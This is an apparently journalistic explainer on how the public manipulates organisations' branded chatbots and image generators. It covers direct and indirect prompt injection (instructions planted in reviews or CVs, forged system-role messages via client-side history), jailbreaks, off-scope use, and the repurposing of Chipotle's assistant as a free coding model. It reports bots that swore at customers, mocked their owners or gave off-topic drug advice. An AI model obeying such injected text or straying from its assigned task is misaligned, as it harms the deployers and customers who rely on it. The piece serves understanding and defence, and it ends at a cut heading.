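# How the public abuses organisations' chatbots and image generators, and how organisations respond

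## What is a branded generative tool, and how can a user turn it against its owner?

A branded generative tool is a chatbot, voice agent, or image or video generator that an organisation offers to the public under its own name, usually running on an AI model that another company built. The parcel firm DPD had one in its online customer chat. In January 2024, a London customer who couldn't get help from it asked it to write a poem about how bad DPD was and then to swear, and it did both. One post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in a day, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*.

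Such tools became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many websites get theirs as a plugin, an add-on that a site owner can install without knowing how to program. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of the public web for 17 of these plugins and found them on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 by April 2025. Plugins mostly serve small businesses, but local governments, universities, charities and international airports had also installed them. The count is rough because it leaves out larger customer-service platforms such as Zendesk and includes sites without a working chatbot. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites, only 125 had a chatbot that worked.

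Most people who open one of these tools presumably want an answer. Some want to see what else it will do, for fun or for free computing, and a few want money or other people's data.

### Who controls what

The model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. It decides what the model should refuse to do for anyone and sets the format in which text reaches the model. The deployer is the organisation whose name is on the tool, such as DPD in the case above. It chooses what the tool is for, writes the standing instructions, picks the pages the tool may draw on and decides which actions, if any, the tool can take.

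Often a vendor builds or runs the tool for the deployer. Chipotle, the burrito chain, launched its ordering assistant Pepper in 2020 on software from IPSoft, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*. In the plugin market, some site owners connect their own server directly to the model provider and pay the provider's bill themselves. Others pay a vendor a regular fee, adjust the chatbot through the vendor's control panel, and never see how the vendor passes messages along.

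Outsiders rarely care about this division of labour. When a security hole in McDonald's hiring chatbot became public, McDonald's blamed its vendor, Paradox.ai, for an "unacceptable vulnerability", and Paradox.ai's chief legal officer accepted the blame. App Developer Magazine still titled its story *McDonalds AI Hiring Bot Breach*.

The user controls the words that go into the tool, and sometimes more than that, as the next few paragraphs explain. A bystander is someone who never opened the tool and controls nothing about it, but is harmed by it anyway. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case that the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire found while testing customer-service chatbots. Some of them would email a user a copy of the conversation, and De Ceukelaire could use that feature to send a fraudulent email to somebody else from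 the company's own trusted address.

### One message, from the browser to the reply

A shopper looking at a kettle on a retailer's website might ask in the chat window whether the kettle is quiet and where the order they placed on Monday is.

The chat window is a small program that runs in the shopper's browser, on a machine the shopper controls, and sends questions to a server. In 14 of the 17 plugins, it sent them as ordinary web requests. Each such request is handled separately from earlier ones, so some part of the system has to keep track of the conversation. Eight plugins relied on the browser to do this. The browser sent back some or all of the conversation with each new question, and the server did not check whether it had been altered. A shopper with a little technical skill could therefore rewrite the assistant's earlier replies. In seven of the eight, the shopper could also add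 a message labelled as the deployer's own instructions, which made unwanted results three to eight times more likely in the researchers' tests. The maker of the most popular plugin has since fixed this.

The server belongs to the retailer or to its vendor. Conventional code on the server can check whether the shopper has logged in, cap the number of questions per hour, and attach the key used to bill for the model. It then puts together the text that the model will work from, starting with the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, which shoppers normally never see. A kettle shop's system prompt might tell the model to answer questions about products, deliveries and returns, to stay polite, and not to discuss competitors. Kaya and colleagues found that live system prompts range from minimal guidance to long lists of prohibitions meant to resist attack.

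The model has no information about this kettle, so the server looks it up. Software compares the question with stored fragments of the retailer's web pages and adds the closest matches to the text, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The fragments usually come from a scraper, a program that copies the visible text on a page, which on a product page includes customers' reviews. Scrapers in 15 of the 17 plugins collected such third-party text. To test how common this is on real sites, the researchers picked 100 online shops at random and, where a shop displayed reviews, asked its chatbot why a named customer had complained. Chatbots at 13 of the shops answered with details from the review. The number with access to reviews is probably higher, since some of the others declined to discuss individual customers.

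The model now receives the instructions, page fragments, conversation and question together. It generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The page fragments may be enough to answer a question about the kettle, but not one about Monday's order, and the model has no direct access to the order database. It can instead generate a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its details, such as "look up this order number". The retailer's software carries out or rejects the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Refunds, bookings and emails can work in the same way, so it matters a great deal which requests the software will carry out.

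Before sending the answer back, a careful deployer runs it through a guardrail, a check outside the model that can block or replace a bad reply. The reply then appears in the shopper's browser, next to the retailer's logo. An image generator works in much the same way, but it returns a picture, and ideally the deployer checks both the request and the picture.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell an order from a remark

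Along the way, the owner's instructions, a stranger's review and the shopper's question became one piece of text. Telephone networks once had a similar problem. They carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right note could give the network commands. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog *Schneier on Security*, describes how a 1980s standard called Signaling System 7 fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel.

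In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form, hoping the database will run them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never runs the typed text as a command.

Language models have no equivalent. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database engine processes instructions and data differently, whereas a model has no separate place for commands and only predicts the next token from the text so far.

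Model providers label each message with a role (system for the deployer, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's own earlier replies, tool for results from other software) and train the model to give the system role the most weight. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. It makes attacks fail more often, but it is a learned tendency, so it can't guarantee that they will. It also depends on the software around the model applying the labels correctly. Seven of the 17 plugins placed text from scraped pages in the system role, which gave a customer's review the same priority as the shop's own instructions.

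In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Barath Raghavan compare the model to a drive-through worker. If a driver orders a cheeseburger and then demands the contents of the cash drawer, the worker refuses, knowing what the job is and who is asking. A model has much less of that context. Schneier and Raghavan say nobody knows whether a model can be immune to prompt injection as long as commands and outside input share a channel. David C is more pessimistic and thinks complete protection may never come, so a language model may be the wrong basis for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

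### Injection, jailbreak and off-scope use

In *direct prompt injection*, a user writes a message to override the deployer's instructions. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who used a single message to get Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions.

*Indirect prompt injection* means hiding instructions in content that the tool reads. A job applicant might use invisible text in a CV to instruct the recruiter's software to approve them. An attacker could also plant instructions in a review on a shopping site. The planted text stays in the chatbot's store of knowledge and can harm other customers when they ask about the product.

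A *jailbreak* is an attempt to get around the model provider's safety rules and has little to do with the deployer. For example, a chatbot that refuses a direct request for weapon-making instructions might provide them if the user asks for them as part of a story. The same rules apply whether the user is talking to a kettle shop's chatbot or to the provider's own assistant.

*Off-scope use* means getting the tool to do something outside its job, such as writing a computer program for a shopper. The request may be harmless in itself, but the deployer pays for the computing. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) treats this as essentially a form of prompt injection. That seems too broad, because a shopper who asks for a program doesn't override any instruction if the system prompt never limited the model to the shop's products.

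People mix up the labels in practice. CX Foundation (2026), a customer-service site, classes the DPD episode as jailbreaking, but swearing at a customer probably broke only the parcel firm's own rules. The chatbot told the customer that it was not allowed to swear, then swore when asked, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*. That makes the swearing a very mild direct injection. The poem is harder to classify because, without DPD's system prompt, an outsider cannot tell whether it broke an instruction or whether nobody had thought to write one.

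### Manipulation, error and forgery

Plenty of embarrassing output involves no attacker. In January 2025 the British bank Virgin Money's chatbot told off a customer for typing the word "virgin", and the bank apologised (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'*). New York City's MyCity assistant, meant to help small businesses, misrepresented city policies and suggested illegal actions, according to the trade site CX Today. In both cases the users wanted a correct answer, and the fault lay with the tool or with whoever set it up.

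Manipulation requires intent, which can be hard to judge. Schneier and Raghavan repeat a story about a Taco Bell drive-through ordering system that crashed when a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water. That was surely a prank, though the customer only placed an order and overrode no instructions. Manipulation can also coincide with a system error. DPD's customer was plainly goading the chatbot, but DPD said an error had occurred after a system update the day before, which would explain why the goading worked that week.

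In a forgery, the tool never produced the words. Anybody can alter the text on a page in their own browser and take a screenshot, so a screenshot alone proves little. DPD's case is solid because the company admitted it, but the evidence for others is much weaker. *McDonald's Chatbot* (Pignati, 2026), a post on a security vendor's blog, states as fact that a McDonald's customer-service bot wrote Python code for users, but credits the story to DEV Community, a site where programmers publish their own posts. Press accounts also conflict over whether Chipotle's Pepper wrote code, as Gizmodo reported. Both stories are plausible but unconfirmed.

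A deployer that keeps full records can settle such a dispute in minutes. But the eight plugins that did not check the conversation history also gave no sign in their control panels that a user had tampered with it. A user could therefore invent the earlier messages and get a real reply from the model.

### What the name on the tool changes

A rude poem about a parcel company spread around the world after the company's own chatbot wrote it. Hardly anyone would notice if a general-purpose assistant wrote the same poem on request, partly because people read text under an organisation's logo as the organisation speaking. They have reason to, because it often is. Customers go to an airline's site to learn its rules, and a shopkeeper who asks a city's assistant about the law may act on the reply. In a small-claims case, Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own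 actions after the bot promised a customer a discount that the airline would not honour. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers all making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invented.

Attribution can't be the only reason these incidents embarrass owners, though. People laughed at the DPD poem because the company's customer chatbot could write verse but couldn't find a parcel, not because they believed DPD considered itself the worst delivery firm in the world. Disclaimers do little to prevent this kind of embarrassment. Snap warned users of its 2023 chatbot that the answers might be biased, incorrect or harmful. Such a warning may lead readers to give an answer less weight, but it doesn't change the impression that the owner has lost control of its product.

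Model providers also have brands. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that Google's shares fell by nearly 8 per cent in a day, losing $109 billion in value, after its assistant Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in a Google promotional video. Investors treated the error as a reflection on the company.

A government's chatbot can cause trouble for it even when no user is trying to manipulate the tool. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump introduced a chatbot to answer questions for US federal agencies, and within days Miraflor (2026), in *Is Trump's AI chatbot disproving his own claims?*, described answers that contradicted him. Those answers carried more weight because they came from the government's own chatbot.

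## What have people made organisations' chatbots say?

People taught chatbots to misbehave long before today's language models existed. SimSimi, a chat app that the developer ISMaker created in 2002, let its users teach it replies. Thailand banned it in 2012 after users taught it to swear and to criticise leading politicians. In April 2018 it went out of service in Brazil, where many children used it, after complaints of sexual language, bullying and death threats. Microsoft's Tay, a bot meant to sound like a 19-year-old American, launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and learned from the people who talked to it. Some of them sent it racist and sexist messages, and it began posting similar messages to others. Many of the worst tweets came from users who asked Tay to repeat their words, but when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied, without being given the words, that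 it was made up. Microsoft shut the bot down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, blamed a coordinated attack, and apologised.

SimSimi and Tay learned from their users, so one group's messages affected the replies strangers got. A branded chatbot built on a current language model does not normally learn from its visitors. If someone gets it to swear, only they see the reply, and it becomes a problem for the company when they post a screenshot. The main exception is text planted in a product review, which can affect the replies other visitors get.

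Bots that answer in public are a little more like Tay. An early one belonged to remoteli.io, a company that connected a Twitter account to an OpenAI model. Users coaxed it into making outlandish claims, which wasn't hard, according to IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks*. Anyone could read its replies as they appeared and see which messages had worked.

### Mockery and off-topic talk

The best-known case is still DPD's. The customer, a classical musician named Ashley Beauchamp, asked the chatbot for a joke, then a poem and swearing, and posted the results on 18 January 2024. The poem describes a useless chatbot named DPD that can't track parcels or say when the driver will come, and everyone rejoices when it shuts down. DPD blamed the previous day's update, and told the Guardian that it had used AI in its chat for years and had switched the AI part off at once. Quiroz-Gutierrez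 found that the chatbot seemed to be back by the following Monday.

The explanation is believable, since an update can drop an instruction or swap one model for another. But swear words are among the easiest things for software to catch. If DPD was running even a crude word filter on outgoing replies, the filter must have failed too, and the statement Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes doesn't mention one.

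Soon after the clothing chain Gap launched a chatbot on its website, someone got it to answer questions about intimacy products, sex toys and Nazi Germany. The technology news site The Information reported that Sierra, the $10 billion start-up whose software runs the chatbot, apologised to Gap. Rachel Whetstone, Sierra's head of communications, blamed a "bad actor" who had been trying since the previous week to jailbreak the chatbots of more than a dozen Sierra clients. EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* reports her explanation that Sierra's abuse detection stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, where somebody had "inadvertently misconfigured" the guardrails. Sierra corrected the settings and Gap kept the chatbot running.

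If that account is right, one attacker tried a dozen or so companies on the same platform, and the only one to fail had the wrong settings. That is close to an experiment, and it would be good evidence that checks outside the model are mainly what prevents misuse. But the account comes from Sierra, which sells those checks and has an obvious interest in saying they worked wherever they were set up properly. EMARKETER also writes of "users" who got round Gap's limits with relative ease, which doesn't sound like one determined attacker. And "jailbreak" is a strong word for a conversation about sex toys, which probably broke only the clothing shop's own rules.

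People may get a chatbot to go off topic without any malice. A reporter for The Information tried the website chatbots of two software companies and got off-topic answers from both. Glean, which sells AI search to businesses, had a chatbot that recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a holiday party of about 20 people, then gave medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. AutoRabit helps programmers manage their code, and its chatbot answered a question about psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, by suggesting that first-time users take a smaller dose.

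Neither answer is outrageous, and a general-purpose assistant might well try to help by saying the same about a first dose. The answers are embarrassing because a firm that sells tools to programmers has no reason to advise anybody about hallucinogens, and surely nobody at the firm had decided to. This is a clear case of off-scope use, and the evidence is better than for most of the cases that began as a viral post because a reporter got the answers first-hand.

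Chatbots can also go off topic without any encouragement from users. In February 2026 customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths posted conversations in which its assistant, Olive, brought up its "mother" and her family troubles unprompted. According to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), Woolworths traced this to human-written lines meant to make Olive more personable, and removed them. Without the company's explanation or the earlier part of the conversation, an outsider who saw a screenshot of Olive talking about its mother couldn't tell whether a user had tricked it into doing so.

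### Darth Vader in Fortnite

Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its shooting game Fortnite on 16 May 2025. Players spoke to him aloud and he answered in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had played the part and died the year before. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* names Google's Gemini and the voice company ElevenLabs as Epic's partners. Epic had consulted Jones's family, who said in a statement published by Disney that he had always wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing the character.

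The update went live at 7 am Eastern time. By 8:30 people on X were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while demanding to know what he ate. Vader repeated her swear words and said that such vulgarity did not become her. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that another user posted something worse about 40 minutes later. By the following week, PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) described racist slurs as well as homophobic ones.

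Epic said that it had pushed out a fix within 30 minutes "of this happening in-game", and that it shouldn't happen again. It is unclear when Epic started counting. If it was counting from Loserfruit's clip, the worse clip appeared after the fix, so the fix hadn't fully worked. If it was counting from the slur, it had left the swearing alone for over half an hour. PinkNews mentions "fixes" in the plural, which suggests that one wasn't enough.

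The trick in Loserfruit's clip closely resembles what people did to Tay. The character told her off, in keeping with its part, but quoted her swearing as it did so. She hadn't overridden any instructions. A system that has to guess what an instruction not to swear covers may take it to allow quoting someone else's swearing. Once a player cuts the clip to the two or three offending words, listeners hear only Darth Vader saying them.

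Voice probably makes this kind of abuse more harmful than text does. In the Vader case, the words were spoken in the recognisable voice of a real man who could no longer object, in a game with many young players. The case is also one of the better-documented incidents of its kind. Streamers play live in front of an audience, so the speech is harder to fake convincingly than a line in a chat window, and Epic admitted that the incident happened.

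### Free computing

Some users care more about getting free use of the model than about making the chatbot say something funny. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, starts at $20 a month and that the price rises quickly with heavy use. A visitor who can get a shop's chatbot to write code gets that help at someone else's expense.

On 6 March 2026 a user on X announced a way to use Claude free through Amazon's customer support. CX Foundation interprets this as people tricking Rufus, the shopping assistant Amazon launched in 2024, into going off-task, but the post refers to customer support, which might be a different tool. Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, gave CX Foundation another example of Rufus going off-task. On 24 March the site reported that Amazon, unlike Chipotle, had not tightened the restrictions on its assistant.

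The same month, Nishant Hooda posted on LinkedIn that Pepper, the ordering assistant of the burrito chain Chipotle, would answer coding questions if a user nudged it off its task. Hooda is chief executive of Docket, which CX Foundation lists among products for testing chatbots, so the post could win him customers, though that doesn't make it false. CX Foundation reported that Chipotle had since stopped customers from having irrelevant conversations with Pepper.

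Maksim Soltan, a developer, then worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with its server and built a connection that let other programs use Pepper as a general language model. Rob Dezendorf, a "creative technologist" in Brooklyn, added that connection to OpenCode, a free coding program, gave it Chipotle's colours and released it as ChipotlAI Max. By 4 June 2026, 824 people had starred the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and there were dozens of copies. Dezendorf's page invited others to do the same to the chatbots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia. Chipotle changed its system to close the connection and, as of Gizmodo's article, had not sued. Dezendorf called what he had done "definitely not legal", though lawyers are less sure.

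He told Gizmodo that it started as a joke, and that he had hoped Chipotle would contact him about a marketing collaboration. He also thought there was "a weird truth to it", because so many people want AI tools they can't afford. His motives were mixed, and an owner trying to work out who is attacking its chatbot would see the same traffic from a prankster as from someone who wanted free code.

The two articles seem to conflict, since CX Foundation reported that Pepper was fixed in March and Gizmodo described it serving ChipotlAI Max about two months later. Both can be right if Chipotle restricted what people could do in the chat window but left the server behind it open to other programs. That would be an easy mistake to make when the chat window runs in the visitor's own browser.

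It is unclear how much this cost Chipotle. CX Foundation says the company risked spending a lot on tokens, while Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, told Gizmodo that its costs weren't meaningfully affected. Neither gives a figure. An occasional programming question typed into a chat window costs the owner almost nothing, but a coding program can send long requests all day. The bill would depend on how many people actually connected, and GitHub stars don't show this, since people may star a project only because they find the joke funny.

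### Were the fast-food screenshots real?

All of this assumes that Pepper could write code. Some people think it never did, mainly because of a similar story about McDonald's.

In the McDonald's version, a customer-service bot named Grimace, after the chain's mascot, wrote working Python code, added notes on the code's efficiency, and then asked whether the customer would like McNuggets or a burger. The posts told people to stop paying for Claude. Pignati, writing for a security vendor, dates the episode to April 2026 and cites it, along with similar failures at Chipotle and the supermarket chain Alcampo, as confirmation that the whole industry is at risk.

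The magazine Fast Company looked into the story, according to V8 Global's *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake*, a post for a London business network. According to the post, McDonald's investigated internally and found no evidence that anyone had ever got its bot to write code, and the screenshots and videos were probably fabricated. The post also says the Chipotle image from a month earlier was "confirmed Photoshopped".

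The McDonald's story is most likely fake, though V8 Global is a weak source for that. It dates the McDonald's posts to late 2024, about a year and a half too early, and doesn't say who confirmed the Photoshopping or how. Still, its main claim about McDonald's is specific and fairly easy to believe. The company has records of what its bot wrote, and a false denial would be risky because any customer could open the chat and disprove it. Also, nobody seems to have built a working program on top of the McDonald's bot, the way Soltan and Dezendorf did with Chipotle's.

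The evidence on Chipotle is stronger. Gizmodo names the developers, describes code that anyone could download and inspect, and reports that Chipotle changed its product in response, which suggests the connection was real. According to the project's page, quoted in *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026), Pepper could solve the puzzles programmers practise on for job interviews and ran on IPSoft's Amelia software rather than on Claude or GPT.

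Gizmodo's report has gaps too. It quotes Dezendorf and two legal experts but nobody from Chipotle, and the reporter doesn't describe trying the program. Pepper also dates from 2020, when an ordering bot would have worked from scripts and could not have written Python. For the story to be true, somebody must have added a language model since then. That is likely enough, because most makers of such software have done so, but Gizmodo doesn't confirm it.

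Most likely, Pepper did answer coding questions for some weeks in the spring of 2026, and at least some of the pictures that made it famous were fakes. A fake image of Pepper writing code would not show that it couldn't write code. Someone may well have doctored a picture of something the bot could do, because a clean, funny exchange spreads better than a real one.

Restaurant chains have particular reason to be wary of viral posts. The trade magazine Restaurant Business describes one that was reshared 12,000 times and badly distorted what Chipotle's chief executive, Scott Boatwright, had said about the chain's customers. He had told analysts on a public call that many core customers come from households earning $100,000 or more and that he wanted to focus on them. He said nothing about raising prices, and the finance chief said on the same call that increases would stay below inflation.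 Fox News and the New York Post still ran negative headlines. Coverage in several news outlets therefore does little to confirm a story, because they may all be relying on one post.

### Governments and politicians

In February 2026 the US government added a chatbot for questions about food to realfood.gov, the website for its new dietary guidelines. The chatbot recommended foods to insert into the rectum, as 404 Media reported in *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum*, and answered a question about which part of the human body is the most nutritious to eat.

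People probably didn't manipulate the chatbot here. The question box sent whatever they typed to the public site of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The White House confirmed to Nextgov/FCW that this was the publicly available version (*Trump's nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk's Grok*). So there seem to have been no government instructions for users to get round, and Grok answered silly questions as it would have anywhere else. The mistake was to put a government's name on a question box that led to an unrestricted chatbot.

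The owner made only a small change. On the morning of 9 February the page still told visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food". After Nextgov/FCW sent questions, the owner replaced "Grok" with "AI", but the box still sent people to grok.com. If anything, the new wording made the box look more like the government's own work until visitors reached Grok. The White House said that people were free to use any AI model and that Grok was an approved government tool. It did not answer questions about the site's guardrails.

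Critics objected less to the silly answers than to the choice of Grok, which had called itself "MechaHitler" the previous summer and more recently had produced sexualised images of women and children. Donald Moynihan, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, said the arrangement "trades on public trust in the government" to win users for the world's richest man. When Nextgov/FCW asked Grok why officials had chosen it, it replied that an ideological fit with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had probably played a large part, and that the recommendation subtly boosted a company friendly to the administration. The reply is an example of a tool embarrassing its owner, but it isn't evidence of why officials picked Grok, because the model had no special access to their reasons and generated a plausible guess.

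Mark Sewards, a Labour member of the British parliament, considered the risk of abuse before launching a voice chatbot in August 2025. It spoke as him, in his own accent, to answer constituents when his office was closed. Firstpost's *‘UK’s first virtual MP’* (2025) names the vendor as Neural Voice, based in his constituency. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with his speeches and standard casework answers added. Sewards writes in *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology* that he tested it extensively and sent it to journalists first because he knew they would try to break it.

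PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP* describes a journalist's hour-long conversation with the chatbot on launch day. The chatbot refused to insult other politicians, rank the parties or write a speech for parliament. But it did assign each party a biscuit, write a haiku about Reform UK leader Nigel Farage, choose a drag name for Sewards and write him a profile for the dating app Tinder, although he is married with children.

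The Tinder profile got more attention, but another answer may have mattered more. When a reporter asked about earlier Labour governments, the chatbot said, in Sewards's voice, that Tony Blair's decision to enter the Iraq war had damaged public trust in the party. Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq. He explained that the tool was drawing on his policy positions and on other answers he had given it. The reporter got this ordinary-sounding opinion by asking an ordinary political question, not by tricking the chatbot.

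After the interview Sewards promised to "tighten" the chatbot. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* credits its own prompting for the extra safeguards, while Sewards describes a longer process. Some people spent hours trying to break the tool. One person in Ukraine held long conversations with it, trying and failing to get it to declare support for a repressive regime. But Sewards found that the looser limits needed for a useful conversation also let through requests for dating profiles. After thousands of conversations he tightened the limits until the chatbot responded only to key phrases, which made it hard to distinguish from an old-fashioned scripted bot. He read every transcript himself, and the chatbot saved him no time.

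American campaigns' chatbots have reached far more people than Sewards's did. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a Democratic-aligned group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos, a company that texts voters and has a chatbot answer any reply. It messaged more than a million voters and started over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, Deseret News reported. Convos trains its chatbots on a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points. Its co-founder Tom Carroll says anyone who has received a text can write back with a question until the campaign ends.

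There seems to be no documented case of anyone getting a campaign chatbot to disown its candidate in the 2026 midterms, although a rival's supporters would have an obvious motive to try. Users did turn a Swedish party's video tool against the party. The campaign bots may be well built. There are also few chances to catch one out, since only about one in a hundred of the voters Convos messaged got into a conversation. The conversations are private texts, so other people see a strange answer only if the voter shares it. Even then, the campaign could plausibly deny it, because a screenshot of a text message is even easier to fake than one of a website.

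### Which incidents get recorded

Almost everything known about this kind of abuse comes from users who thought an answer was worth posting and reporters who went looking for examples. Both favour answers that are funny or shocking and fit in a single picture, such as a chatbot calling its owner the worst delivery firm in the world. Answers that give a worried person bad advice about a drug dose usually don't meet those criteria, and the person may never learn that the advice was bad. The known cases also lean towards famous organisations, since a swearing chatbot at a local plumber's would interest hardly anyone outside the town.

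The cases therefore can't show how often people try to abuse these tools or how often they succeed. Measuring that would require records of failed attempts, which users rarely post. Sierra's claim of attempts on more than a dozen clients and a single success gives some rare evidence of failures, as do Sewards's thousands of transcripts, though he doesn't say how many callers were trying to break the tool. Tests by reporters suggest that a determined person needed an hour or less to get a silly answer out of several of the tools that the public could use in 2025 and early 2026, but a reporter on assignment is not a typical customer.

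Owners' explanations also deserve some caution. DPD blamed an update, Sierra blamed an attacker and a wrong setting, and Woolworths blamed its own script. All three explanations may be true, and Woolworths had the least reason to invent one because it blamed itself, but none of the companies seems to have published records that would let outsiders check. Only the organisations that store the conversations could say how common abuse is, and they gain very little by reporting it.

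## What have people made branded image and video generators produce?

Most of the chatbot embarrassments reached the public as screenshots that included the user's question, so anyone who saw DPD's poem could also see that a customer had asked for it. An image generator produces a file that doesn't show the user's request. Someone who comes across the file on social media sees only the result, often with the organisation's logo or spokesman in it.

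Pictures are also harder to check than text. Software can search a reply for swear words, but to stop an offensive picture it has to work out who or what the picture shows. The offence may also depend on facts that aren't visible. For example, a portrait of Harold Shipman shows a bearded man in glasses, and is offensive only because he was an English doctor who murdered his patients.

A chatbot's rude reply can insult someone, but a generated photograph or video can show them doing something they never did. A political party that lets the public generate videos of its own leader has accepted some of that risk on the leader's behalf, whereas a stranger whose photo a user uploads has not agreed to any risk and may never have heard of the tool.

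### A name on the prime minister's sign

In July 2025 the Moderate Party, the conservative party of Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, put an AI video tool on its website so that people could send others a personal invitation to join the party. A general election was due the next year. The user typed a name, and the tool made a video of Kristersson holding a sign with that name.

The broadcaster TV4 noticed that the tool didn't filter names and tried Adolf Hitler's. 404 Media's *Swedish Prime Minister Pulls AI Campaign Tool* describes a video in which Kristersson appears on a newspaper above the headline "Sweden needs Adolf Hitler". Briefly's *Swedish Moderates pull plug on AI site*, which summarises a report by the English-language news site The Local, mentions a sign reading "We need you, Adolf Hitler" and a question to Hitler about becoming a party colleague. Both are probably describing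 the same video. The tool also produced greetings to Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, and Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011.

It is less clear how much the public joined in. 404 Media writes that "people" used the tool to ask Hitler for support, but the video it describes came from TV4. Maria Sognefors, the party's operational campaign manager, said the party switched the service off shortly after realising that people could abuse it. Her account fits a newsroom test at least as well as a wave of pranks, so the case is weak evidence of what ordinary Swedes did with the tool.

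Sognefors also said that similar past campaigns had used a blacklist of forbidden names, but that this one had none. The new tool therefore went out without a partial fix that was already known. Sierra described a similar lapse at Gap.

TV4 filled in the form as the party intended, so the case is neither a prompt injection nor a jailbreak. It is hard even to call it off-scope use, because the tool was designed to make a sign for whatever name the user typed. The party had fixed Kristersson's face, his words and the setting, which together formed a warm invitation, and the user could change only the name. Because the name was a free-text field, anyone entered there appeared to have the prime minister's personal endorsement, and TV4 could show him inviting a dictator.

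A blacklist would have blocked the name Hitler, but not the name of a murderer remembered only in one town, or a misspelling that viewers can still read. It would also have rejected anyone who shares a name with someone on the list. The party could have offered a fixed choice of names instead, but then most people couldn't have sent the video to a friend.

Artificial intelligence contributed fairly little to this, since ordinary editing software can put a name on a sign. The video was embarrassing because it came from the party's own website. By 2025 anyone could use a general-purpose generator to fake a video of a prime minister, which his party could then denounce as a fake, but the Moderates couldn't do that with a video their own tool had made.

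### Campaigns that went wrong without generative AI

Eight years earlier, the British crisp maker Walkers had made much the same mistake with photographs. Its #WalkersWave campaign asked people to post selfies on Twitter for a chance to win Champions League tickets. Each selfie went into a video in which Gary Lineker, the former England footballer who advertised the crisps, held it up as part of a Mexican wave. He thanked the people pictured for "uniting with other fans", according to Marketing Mag's *Selfie strife*.

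On 25 May 2017 people sent in photos of Shipman instead. Other videos showed Lineker holding up pictures of the serial killers Fred West and Peter Sutcliffe, the disgraced BBC presenter Jimmy Savile, the entertainer Rolf Harris, who had recently left prison, and Joseph Stalin (HuffPost UK, 2017). One user chose Joe Biden.

The results appeared on Walkers' own Twitter feed. This made things worse than in the Swedish case, where the tool gave the video to the person who requested it, who then decided whether to share it. Walkers deleted some of the tweets, but people had already shared many of them hundreds of times, and The Journal's *Walkers apologises after competition saw Gary Lineker holding pictures of serial killers* reported that Twitter users had saved most of the videos. The company shut down the campaign, apologised for the offence and blamed "irresponsible and offensive posts by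 individuals".

That was accurate, but the individuals were predictable. A month later, the law firm Lewis Silkin told its clients that brands had already heard the lesson that "the British public love nothing more than a piss-take". The firm's *Playing with fire* (2017) called it a huge leap of faith for Walkers to give Twitter its logo and the face of its star ambassador. A member of staff checking each photo before it went out would surely have recognised Shipman and Stalin, but the checks would have slowed the campaign, and perhaps nobody at Walkers wanted that.

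Coca-Cola has also had trouble filtering typed text, which ought to be easier than recognising faces. The company lets customers put up to 18 characters of their own text on a can. After people complained on social media about which messages it accepted, reporters tested a range of phrases. Fox Business' *Coca-Cola's personalized cans show inconsistent enforcement against disallowing controversial phrases, groups* reports that the filter blocked "Jesus is Lord" and "Make America Great". It accepted "Defund the Police", references to paedophiles, and "Proud Boys", the name of a far-right American group.

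Fox chose its test phrases with conservative readers in mind, and a left-leaning outlet might have picked others and found the opposite bias. But the result is specific, and when Fox published it anyone could have checked it by typing the same words. It also shows that once a filter covers religion and politics, and not just dictators, its refusals can embarrass the owner as much as its failures to block something, because customers compare what the company blocked with what it allowed. A refusal on a company's own website looks like company policy, even if a contractor wrote the word list years ago and nobody has looked at it since.

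### Company image generators in 2023

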